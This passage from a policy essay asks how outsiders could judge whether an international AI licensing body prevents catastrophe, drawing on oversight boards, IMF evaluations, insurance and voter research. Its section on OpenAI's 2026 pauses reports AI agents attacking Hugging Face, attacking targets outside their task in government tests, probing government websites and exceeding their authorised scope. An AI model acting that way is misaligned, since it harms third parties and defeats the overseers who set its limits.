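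A few doubtful answers can reduce an impressive total of claimed successes to very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claimed success has an 80% chance of involving a real threat, a 30% chance that the people behind a real threat could have carried it out, a 20% chance that nothing else would have stopped them, and a 50% chance that the institution ended the threat instead of postponing it. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance that the success averted a disaster, so 54 such successes would be expected to have averted about 1.3 disasters.

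Preventing one disaster may still justify a programme. Postponing one also has some value, because the authorities get another chance to stop it. But the institution should claim the 1.3 and let others decide whether the programme was worth the cost.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In 2026 OpenAI held back its own work several times on safety grounds. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused the deployment-focused part of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause on training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. Later that month Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped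 the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions are public, and they took the company time and probably cost it money. They suggest that its managers took the danger seriously, or at least worried about appearing not to. They don't show what would have happened if the company had decided differently.

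Press accounts differ on which threat prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India tied it to the agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), tied it to earlier incidents involving US government websites. Outsiders can't estimate what a pause prevented unless they know which threat it was meant to address.

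The evidence that the models were capable of some harm is stronger. About 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack, and an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in British government tests. These incidents make further break-ins plausible, but they don't establish that GPT-6.1 Astra could have caused a catastrophe. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what tasks OpenAI gave the model, how often it exceeded its authority and what it did when it succeeded.

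Other barriers might have prevented some of the harm. OpenAI had already stopped the affected training run in September, so the broader pause should be credited only with preventing harm from the other work. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the company could have limited the release and filtered dangerous requests, as it had for GPT-6 Astra. Dropping the release prevented only the harm that would have got past those limits. It also did not reduce the risk inside the company. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so refusing to release those models to the public would not have stopped it.

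A pause only delays the danger unless the company makes the model safer in the meantime. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 40 of 200 test runs before a two-week pause. If it does so in only 4 of 200 comparable runs afterwards, on tasks the developers didn't train it for, the pause gave the company time to make a real improvement. If it still does so in 40, the pause has only delayed the danger.

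A licensing body could let an outside laboratory test, in isolation, a random sample of the models it refused to license. If most of them lacked the dangerous ability, its refusals were preventing less than it claimed. Counting each refusal as a disaster averted would be a poor measure, because a body that refused every application would have the best record.

### How the IMF read four calm years

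Institutions can also mistake a period of calm for safety. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its members' economies and is supposed to warn them of dangers. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office, which works separately from IMF management, reported on how well the IMF had done this from 2004 to 2007, just before the global financial crisis. The office found that the IMF had given few clear warnings and that its main message had remained optimistic.

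Iceland was one of the worst cases. By 2007 its banks held assets worth almost ten times the country's annual output. IMF staff noted the banks' size but didn't treat it as an urgent problem, and called the country's medium-term prospects enviable. The banks collapsed in October 2008.

The evaluators blamed groupthink and a widespread assumption that a major crisis in a large, rich economy was unlikely. Staff had little incentive to disagree. Raghuram Rajan, then the Fund's chief economist, had warned in 2005 that changes in finance were making the world riskier, but his warning had little effect on the Fund's work. Some staff were also reluctant to challenge the authorities of rich countries, who had better data and many more economists. Inspectors at the licensing body could easily be just as reluctant to challenge the leading AI companies of its founding states.

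The evaluators had the advantage of hindsight, since they reported more than two years after Iceland's banks failed. After a crisis, it is much easier to find the warnings that people ignored than to count the equally confident warnings that turned out to be wrong. An evaluator of the licensing body would have to publish on a fixed schedule, while there was still time to prevent a crisis. It could ask the staff each year for anonymous estimates of the risk and publish the whole range, so that management couldn't hide a worried minority behind an optimistic average.

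The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office shows that an institution can pay for severe public criticism of itself. But the office answers to the IMF's executive board, where the largest economies have the most votes. A similar office at the licensing body would answer to the founders, so an excluded state would reasonably want someone else to check its claims as well.

### Information in place of proof

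Outsiders can rarely measure how much an institution achieves. Buchanan and Keohane argue that outsiders can still see whether the institution releases the information they would need. If the institution persistently fails to cooperate, that alone creates a presumption that it is illegitimate.

A body that refuses a reasonable request for its inspection records should lose much more trust than it would gain by releasing them. Suppose an effective body would refuse 10% of the time and an ineffective one 50% of the time. The ineffective body is then five times as likely to refuse, but the effective one is only 1.8 times as likely to release its records (90% against 50%). What outsiders find in the records matters more than the release itself.

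The presumption should rest only on refusals to release information that outsiders could safely have. Any responsible institution will refuse to give out instructions for turning a model into a weapon, so that refusal is no evidence either way.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that information must be affordable to obtain, properly organised and explained, and directed to people who have a reason to use it in judging the institution. A body that put 40,000 unsorted pages online would fail this test. They also want information to reach critics who dispute the standards themselves, so the licensing body couldn't satisfy them by reporting only to the founders' parliaments.

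Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to justify controversial policies in public and give critics a timely chance to respond. They suggest adapting the "notice and comment" procedure of domestic law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers comments before adopting it. The licensing body could do this whenever it proposed to change the capability threshold. An excluded state would still have no vote, but everyone could see which objections the body had not answered.

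An open institution may still achieve nothing. Openness lets outsiders check whether it achieves anything, but they need evaluators with the skill and access to do so.

### Evaluators named by the excluded states

The reliability of a verdict depends on who chose the evaluator. In this invented example, evaluators named by the founders tend to approve, while those named by excluded states tend to criticise.

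| Who named the evaluator | Chance of a favourable verdict if the body is effective | Chance of a favourable verdict if it is ineffective | Strength of a favourable verdict | Strength of an unfavourable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founders | 95% | 70% | 1.4 to 1 for the body | 6 to 1 against it |
| Excluded states | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 for the body | 1.4 to 1 against it |

A verdict is most informative when it goes against the evaluator's bias. If only the founders chose the evaluators, a favorable verdict would be weak evidence that the institution works. An institution that does good work would therefore gain from inviting its critics to take part in the evaluation.

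PCLOB's reviews are a real example. The board is part of the executive branch, and the president appoints its members with the Senate's approval. Its criticism of an executive programme therefore carries more weight than the same criticism from a civil liberties group. Its favourable report on Section 702 is also more believable because the board had just told the government to end the other programme.

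If excluded states choose evaluators, a hostile government could send a spy, or someone who will condemn the institution whatever the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that an international institution needs the consent of every state, because that would give tyrannies a veto over valuable institutions. The same objection applies to letting any one state block a favourable report. The excluded states could instead jointly elect a panel from candidates who had passed a security check, and the institution could reject a limited number of candidates without giving reasons.

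The panel also needs to choose its own evidence, because the body would pick its best cases. The evaluators should draw a random sample of licensing decisions and add any others they want to see. The body should be able to check a draft's factual account, but not its conclusions or recommendations. PCLOB followed this rule when it let the intelligence agencies check its account of how effective the telephone programme had been. Members who disagree should be able to say so in the published report. Two PCLOB members explained in separate statements why they disagreed with two of the board's twelve recommendations, and the other ten were unanimous.

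### What an insurer's price reveals

Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so their prices could provide another outside estimate of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) studies the related question of whether insurers could make frontier AI developers safer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more if it is careless, or refuse to cover it. But insurance also creates moral hazard: the company has less reason to be careful because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Sceptics point to insurers that undercharged to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

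Suppose a developer pays $30 million a year for $1 billion of cover, and any accident would use up the whole amount. If the insurer's costs and profit take $10 million, the remaining $20 million implies a 2% yearly risk of an accident. But insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand. If that extra charge were $10 million of the premium, the implied risk would be 1%. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell which of these the insurer believes.

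The price of insurance would reveal even less about catastrophes. An insurer whose policy is limited to $1 billion pays the same whether an accident causes $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage. Insurers also have no more experience with AI catastrophes than anyone else, so they would be guessing too, although with their own money at stake.

Comparing two prices might be more useful. If insurers charged unlicensed developers 50% more than similar licensed ones, they would presumably think that licences reduced the risk of insured accidents, or that careful companies were more likely to apply for one. Such comparisons couldn't settle whether exclusion was justified, because there would be no insurance prices from a world where the institution was inclusive.

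Trout finds that insurers would do most for AI safety if a single specialised insurer covered a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies leave out. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. Trout expects that governments would have to require such insurance, because the market is unlikely to produce it unaided. This might be a good way to make developers more careful, but it would be a poor way to get an independent estimate of their risk, because the only price would come from an insurer that those developers own.

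Outsiders could learn more from an insurer's refusal to provide cover. If an insurer inspected a licensed developer and then gave up the premium by refusing to cover it, the licensing body ought to find out why.

### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Some evidence about AI risks would help people cause the harm that the institution exists to prevent. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board dealt with a similar problem by reading classified files and writing a public report. David Medine, then the board's chairman, told Congress that the government's review of the report for classified material had led to no changes that affected the board's analysis or recommendations.

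The public could check some of the board's conclusions better than others. Officials had already released information about four of the telephone-records cases, so the board could explain in detail why it was unimpressed. Most of the Section 702 cases remained classified, so the board could publish little more than counts of them. Readers therefore had to trust the board much more to accept its favourable verdict on Section 702. An effective safety institution may have the same problem, since its best successes could be the ones it can say least about.

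The licensing body could set different rules for different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Who sees it first | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on licences, decision times and overall detection rates | Everyone | On a fixed date |
| How a developer got round an inspection | Vetted evaluators | Once the body has fixed the weakness |
| Instructions for using a dangerous capability | A few vetted evaluators | Possibly never |

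Under the middle row, the body would have a reason to fix embarrassing weaknesses slowly. So after a year, it should have to disclose that an unfixed weakness exists, even if it keeps the details secret. Someone other than the body should decide what belongs in the bottom row.

The body could also seal documents that it isn't ready to publish by releasing a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone alters a word. When the body published the document years later, readers could recalculate the code and confirm that the text hadn't changed. This would work well for risk forecasts and for the reasons behind a refusal. But a dishonest body could seal ten contradictory forecasts and later open only the one that came true. To prevent this, the body would have to list every sealed document and eventually open them all to the public or to the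 evaluators.

The rules should be public even when individual cases are secret. Medine reports the board's view that a government should not base an ongoing programme affecting people's rights on an interpretation that nobody could get from reading the law. Excluded states could hardly judge whether the body had followed its rules without knowing them.

### Waiting for proof or acting without it

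After ten years of checking, the evaluators could report that the inspectors are competent and the records are honest, but that nobody knows whether the institution has prevented a catastrophe. Whether it should keep its power would then depend on how much evidence people are entitled to demand.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demanding strong evidence before regulating can leave serious risks unaddressed. It compares this demand to tobacco companies' use of calls for more research to delay regulation. The demand is also unfair when the companies in question hold most of the evidence. The problem is worse for catastrophic risks, because the clearest proof of the danger would be the catastrophe itself.

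The opposite objection is that precaution can justify almost any power. Suppose an official claims that each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that AI will kill all eight billion people. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year, enough to justify very harsh restrictions if they would remove the risk. Even a century without a catastrophe would not refute the estimate. Precaution is also a reason to oppose the licensing body, since a few governments that control frontier AI might abuse it, which could also be a catastrophe.

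The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Bengio chairs, calls this choice an "evidence dilemma". Its 2026 edition warns that governments may get stuck with measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

The two sides agree that policy should help produce evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and colleagues want policy to rest on evidence and to produce more of it, for example through more transparency from developers and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and his coauthors likewise argue that regulation should begin by helping people identify and study the risks. Neither position requires governments to wait for a catastrophe before demanding information.

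The case for precaution is stronger for some of the licensing body's powers than for others. Reporting duties and inspections are fairly easy to justify on limited evidence, because they are less restrictive than a ban and show whether stricter rules are needed. Refusing a licence needs more evidence, though a short delay for further tests needs less than a permanent refusal. Excluding most states from the decisions is the hardest power to defend as a precaution, because it produces no evidence about the danger and reduces the number of people who can check the existing evidence.

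Medine quotes the 9/11 Commission's principle that the burden of proof for keeping a power falls on the government that holds it. A body could still receive authority on only a reasonable suspicion of serious danger, then have to present more evidence each time it asked to keep that authority.

### Authority that expires

A time limit is one way to impose that burden, but the telephone-records programme had time limits for years. A special court had to renew its order about every 90 days, which would mean around 30 renewals from May 2006 to January 2014. The judges normally heard only from the government, and former judges told the board that opposing views would have helped them decide about new programmes. Congress also extended the underlying law twice during those years, while the public didn't know about the bulk collection.

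The deadline became more useful once the facts were public. In January 2014 PCLOB recommended ending the bulk programme. A year later the government still hadn't ended it (Common Dreams, 2015), but Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015. That year Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which effectively ended the programme, according to a later PCLOB report. Public anger after Snowden's disclosures probably mattered at least as much as the deadline. But the deadline meant that members of Congress who wanted to keep the law had to vote for new legislation, and they could no longer claim not to know what the law allowed.

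The licensing body's authority could last for six years at a time. Six years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the body prevents them, but that is long enough to count unlicensed runs, measure decision times and plant several hundred violations. The evaluators would compare the results with criteria the body published before the term began.

Even a good body will sometimes miss a target through bad luck. If it had a 5% chance of missing each of six independent targets, it would miss at least one about 26% of the time. Ending its authority after a single miss would therefore be too harsh. The treaty could allow one miss if the body explained it and published a plan to correct it. After a second miss, the treaty could shorten the body's next term to two years.

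The founders can't be the only ones who vote on renewal, or the vote will become a formality. Buchanan and Keohane treat the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights as a presumptive condition of legitimacy, and suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties that create an institution. Renewal could require approval from a majority of these democracies, including those the licensing body excludes, but no single one could veto it. People in undemocratic states would still have no vote, which is another reason to include their concerns in the evaluators' report.

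An expiry date could also be dangerous. If every licence and inspection stopped on the same day, developers would be free to train anything, and the founders could tell the other states to renew the body or have no protection. Only the exclusion of new members should expire. If the vote fails, the inspectors, licences and safety rules should continue, and the board should open to new members. In the earlier invented example, having any body at all cut the yearly risk by 0.8 percentage points, and exclusion cut it by at most another 0.2.

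The founders could start admitting more members before the first term ends. If they argue that this would cause leaks and slow down decisions, they could test the claim by setting conditions for entry, such as accepting inspections at home, and drawing lots to admit five of the states that meet them. If decisions still took 30 days and the evaluators found no increase in leaks, the founders would have less reason to keep out the next five. The test would have to continue as the board grew, because a leak might go unnoticed for years and five new members might cause fewer problems than fifty.

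The founders might also break their promise to open the board. The excluded states couldn't force them to keep it, but the treaty could specify in advance that breaking it ends the founders' claim to be obeyed. States that had respected the licences could then withdraw their cooperation, though that would raise the risk of unlicensed AI development for everyone.

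## Whether the evidence persuades voters and excluded states

An institution can have good evidence that it prevents catastrophes and still lose its funding or authority, because the people who control them may never hear the evidence or may not believe it. Much of the research on how people respond to prevention is about floods, hurricanes and other natural disasters in the United States. Few people doubt that these dangers are real, so a government can probably get credit more easily for preparing for them than for preventing an AI catastrophe.

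### Relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county after the federal government spent more there in the three years before the election. Their model controlled for lasting differences between counties and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

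Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending won votes, but they detected no effect from preparedness spending. A party that raised relief from $1 to $10 per person gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. The preparedness estimate is fairly precise, since the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is less than a sixth of the effect of relief.

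Ignoring preparedness was probably expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or about $7.37 per dollar spent. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so Healy and Malhotra added the benefits in later cycles, allowing for 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, and put the total at about $15 per dollar spent.

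The statistical error in the 0.105% alone gives the $15 estimate a range of roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average, and the next dollar would probably achieve less, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. But even $3 would be a good return, and the federal government was spending almost 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour. Voters didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is an unlikely cause. They didn't respond to larger projects either. They rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not collective relief such as clearing debris. This is bad news for a safety institution, whose benefits are all collective. Healy and Malhotra also suggest, but didn't test, that voters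 can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations, which is the preparedness paradox.

### Voters who say they want prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

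The respondents then rated an imaginary governor standing for re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to increase disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* also reports that the public is equally interested in preparedness and relief, based on a national survey experiment.

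People may overstate their public spirit in a survey, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Voters approved 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. With so few cases, this shows only that preparedness isn't especially unpopular.

Both studies could be right. The survey respondents read that the governor had spent more on prevention, while real voters had to find out for themselves. There was also little to notice, because federal preparedness spending, excluding grants to firefighters, never exceeded $1.59 per person in the three years before an election. Gilens and colleagues think voters didn't reward this spending because they lacked information about it. If so, publicity should help, and there is weak evidence from one programme that it does. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, gave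 grants to 57 communities for preparedness projects involving local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra report that, relative to their earlier results, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did about 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. They caution that other differences between the counties could explain this.

The survey shows that people will support spending on prevention, but not that they can tell whether the prevention works. A voter who rewards a governor for building a levee would presumably do the same if the levee was going to fail. The licensing body might therefore find it fairly easy to win support for its purpose but much harder to win support for doing its job well.

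Public interest can also fade before the work is finished. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real fall may have been smaller. After an earlier storm, Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its levee programme in the city and planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the levees were still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005. An AI institution that gains support after a serious near miss should ask for several years of funding while people still remember it.

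### Measures that people can see

When people can see only some kinds of prevention, an institution has a reason to do too much of the visible kind. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, models this problem with voters, a government and a terrorist organisation. Voters can see security measures such as airport screening, which work against only one kind of attack, but not measures such as informants inside a terrorist group, which work against many. In the model, a government whose goals differ from its voters' overspends on the visible measures, and terrorists can switch to a method of attack that these measures don't cover.

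A simplified example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists plan ten attacks a year, six on airports and four on trains, and that all ten would succeed if nobody tried to stop them. The government can pay for informants, who would stop half of all attacks, or for airport screening, which would stop 80% of attacks on airports.

| | Successful attacks with informants | Successful attacks with screening |
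|---|---|---|
| Terrorists never change targets | 5 | 5.2 |
| Screening makes half the airport attackers choose trains | 5 | 7.6 |

Voters who can't see the informants can judge the government only by the number of attacks, which depends partly on luck. The government may therefore choose screening, which they can see, even if it expects more attacks as a result. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after September 2001 as a highly visible form of prevention that voters did reward, perhaps too much. Undercover tests in 2015 showed how little the checkpoints could detect.

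The licensing body's visible work would be inspecting well-known developers in the founding states. Searching for undeclared computing clusters would be less visible and might produce nothing to announce for years. Developers could also respond to inspections as the terrorists do to screening, by moving their work to places the body can't reach. If the body put appearances first, we would expect it to spend more on visits to licensed sites in the year before a vote on its renewal. Evaluators could check this by comparing its spending in those years with other years.

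Publishing a separate detection rate for hidden clusters would reduce the temptation, because the body could then get credit for good work that nobody had seen, or lose credit for neglecting that work.

### Prevention that looks self-serving

An institution can also do too little because strictness makes people suspicious of its motives. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) formally models fully rational voters and politicians who have private information about their own motives. The voters are certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than would be good for voters, but they still re-elect these incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

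A simplified example with invented numbers shows how voters can reject a politician for building a levee they wanted. Suppose one politician in five wants to give public contracts to friends, and building levees is a good way to do it. These politicians spend heavily on levees 90% of the time. Honest politicians, who worry about looking corrupt, do so only 10% of the time. When voters see heavy spending, the probability that the politician is corrupt rises from 20% to 69%, so they may vote for someone else even if they wanted the levee. Honest politicians then have a reason to keep spending low, so heavy spending continues to look corrupt.

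Some of the survey evidence counts against this explanation. In Gilens and colleagues' survey, people didn't find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief, and those who distrusted the government still gave priority to prevention. But the respondents were giving their views on policy and on an imaginary governor, not judging whether a real politician might support prevention in order to give contracts to friends.

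An excluded government would have more reason for suspicion. If the licensing body refuses a company from that state, it could be acting for safety or to protect its founders' companies from competition. Suppose a body that cared only about safety would refuse 30% of such applications, and one protecting its founders' companies would refuse 90%. A government that first thought the two motives equally likely would be 75% sure after a single refusal that the body was protecting its founders' companies.

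To avoid this suspicion, a body might approve applications that it ought to refuse. It would do better to publish refusal rates and safety test results for both founders' companies and outsiders. If it refused both equally often when their results were similar, a refusal would be much weaker evidence of a selfish motive. Trusted evaluators would have to check the tests, since the founders could otherwise choose tests that their own companies were likely to pass.

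### Reasons to exaggerate the danger

The preparedness paradox gives an institution a motive to exaggerate threats. In the earlier illustration, the observer's belief that the danger was serious fell from 50% to 39% after ten quiet years. A director who wanted the institution's authority renewed would have to reverse that fall, and the institution would control much of the information about the danger.

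A warning is weaker evidence of danger if the body issuing it would have done so anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid body would issue a grave warning 80% of the time if the danger was serious and 20% of the time if it was slight. A body that cared only about its budget would issue one 95% of the time in either case. Suppose also that an observer is 39% confident that the danger is serious before hearing a warning. Afterwards, the observer would be 72% confident if they were certain that the body was candid, but only 49% confident if they thought it was equally likely to be candid or self-interested.

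The same observer should give much more weight to a reassuring report, because a self-interested body would rarely publish one. A report that the danger was slight would lower the observer's confidence that it was serious from 39% to 16%. A body that admits when a danger has shrunk should therefore be more persuasive when it warns about a growing one.

The body would have more reason to exaggerate some dangers than others. If it said the systems it had licensed were very dangerous, people would ask why it had licensed them. Warnings about unlicensed projects in excluded states would not embarrass it and would strengthen the case for its inspections. An excluded government should therefore be most sceptical when the body warns about unlicensed projects and when it says licensed systems are safe. The founders might sincerely believe both claims, but outsiders would still need independent evidence.

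Outsiders could detect exaggeration most easily in forecasts of events that are common enough to count. If the body predicted ten serious accidents a year for five years and only four happened each year, its record would show 50 predicted accidents and 20 actual ones. The body could reply that its warnings had made developers more careful, so it should have to state in advance how many accidents it expects after people respond to its warnings.

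### What raises confidence in international organisations

An international institution also has to persuade people who know little about how it works. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested what kind of information raises people's confidence in such institutions. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, using online samples designed to match each country's population.

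The researchers randomly assigned respondents to seven groups. Six groups each read a short positive statement about an organisation, such as that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, and the seventh read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. They repeated this for the UN's work on military conflict, the UN's work on climate change, and the IMF. The table shows how much each kind of statement raised average confidence across all three.

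| What the statement described | Procedure or performance | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Performance | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Transparent decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Performance | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | Performance | 0.37 |
| An equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

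All six effects are statistically significant, but none is large. The three statements about performance raised confidence by an average of 0.43 points, and the three about procedure by 0.38. Dellmuth and colleagues conclude that both matter. These findings give founders little reason to expect good performance to make up for everything else.

The low figure for an equal say is only limited encouragement for a body that denies one to most states. All four countries belong to both the UN and the IMF, so the respondents already had some representation. Reading that everyone has an equal say is also different from learning that your own country has none. Dellmuth and colleagues deliberately used positive statements, because people respond more strongly to negative information. News of exclusion could therefore lower confidence by more than 0.26 points, but the experiment didn't test this.

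The results also differ by subject. For the IMF, every statement except the one about an equal say had a significant effect. For military conflict, only the two statements about democracy did, one on transparent decisions and the other on good effects on democracy within countries. For climate change, none did. The licensing body's work is closer to security than to lending money, so it may gain little by telling the public that it solves problems effectively.

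The lack of a significant effect on one subject doesn't prove that the effect was zero. Each group had about 820 people. Assuming their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an effect of 0.35 points would have had an 80% chance of being significant on a single subject. The researchers could easily have missed a smaller one.

A more serious problem for the licensing body is that the experiment presented good performance as a fact. Respondents didn't have to decide whether the organisation really solved problems, and they heard no critic deny it, whereas people would be arguing about exactly that in the licensing body's case. If only half as many people believed the claim as in the experiment, its effect might fall from 0.37 points to about 0.18.

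Claims about procedure would probably remain more persuasive in a real dispute, because outsiders can check them. The body could meet in public as far as security allowed and still decide within 30 days, without giving excluded states a vote. This would give the public some verifiable reasons for confidence, but it would not show that the body had reduced the risk of catastrophe.

### Governments with no seat

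Officials in excluded states can study the evidence in more detail than the public can, but they also have national interests to defend. The licensing body would face criticism like that made in 2010 by Jonas Gahr Støre, then foreign minister of Norway, which is not a member of the G20. He complained that the G20 was "a self-appointed group" without international legitimacy (quoted in Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023, *Communication about Procedure and Performance*). He objected to how the group had been formed, so evidence of good results would not have answered him.

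They also quote Rodrigo Duterte, then president of the Philippines, who said of the UN in 2018 that "it has not prevented any war", though he could hardly have known this. The Philippines was a UN member, so membership alone does not make a leader credit an institution with prevention. These are only two politicians, and both may have been speaking mainly to voters at home.

Some broader evidence suggests that unequal membership reduces support for an organisation. Dellmuth and colleagues report a finding by Tana Johnson that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. The licensing body would go further and give most states no say at all. The vote in November 2026 for the Russian draft resolution on AI suggests that many governments would object, but they were voting on principles, without results from a working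 institution to consider.

Excluded governments have good reasons to discount evidence from the founders, who choose what to measure and benefit from a favourable answer. But the experiments don't show how much they would discount it. The 2019 study and the 2023 chapter both vary what respondents learn about an organisation, not who collected the evidence. The 2023 chapter extends the experiment to seven organisations, including the European Union and the African Union, but for the regional ones it includes only people from member countries. Neither study covered AI or tested how people respond to information about a body that excludes their country.

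The evidence that governments would believe results they had helped to produce is also indirect. Dellmuth and colleagues cite research by Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer, who found that citizens see global environmental governance as more legitimate when civil society is involved. But that research is about taking part in policymaking rather than evaluation, and governments might react differently from citizens. Taking part in an evaluation could also make a government more critical if its experts found that the inspections were worse than the founders had claimed.

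An excluded government might privately accept the evidence but reject it in public, because admitting that the body works would weaken its argument for a seat. Its behaviour would be a better guide to what it believes than its public statements. If it copies the body's safety rules for its own companies or voluntarily reports accidents to the body, it probably believes more than it admits.

A government that fully accepts the evidence may still break the licensing rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country with 1% of the world's population could earn $1 billion a year from an unlicensed AI programme. The programme would add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion, so its expected cost to the world is $10 billion a year. If the country bears 1% of that cost, or $100 million, its government can expect to gain $900 million a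 year by going ahead. To change its decision, the founders would have to offer it something worth more than that, such as access to licensed systems, or threaten it with a loss of that size.

### An experiment in excluded countries

A fairly inexpensive survey experiment could measure how much the source of the evidence matters to the public. Researchers would divide respondents from non-founding countries into four groups. Two groups would read that inspectors had caught 57 of 60 planted violations, and two would read a bad result, such as 20 of 60. In each pair, one group would read that evaluators named by the founders had run the tests, and the other that evaluators named by excluded states had run them. All respondents would then estimate how many real violations the inspectors catch and say separately whether their country should follow the body's rules.

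Keeping those two questions separate matters because people might believe the result but reject the body's authority, which would be consistent with Støre's objection, or the reverse. If ratings are as spread out as assumed earlier, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, roughly twice as many as in the 2019 experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.25-point difference in confidence.

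Governments are harder to survey than voters because there are fewer than 200 of them and their officials may not answer frankly. Researchers could still ask diplomats and regulators the same questions and keep their answers anonymous. Before the first inspections, researchers should also ask them what result would change their minds.
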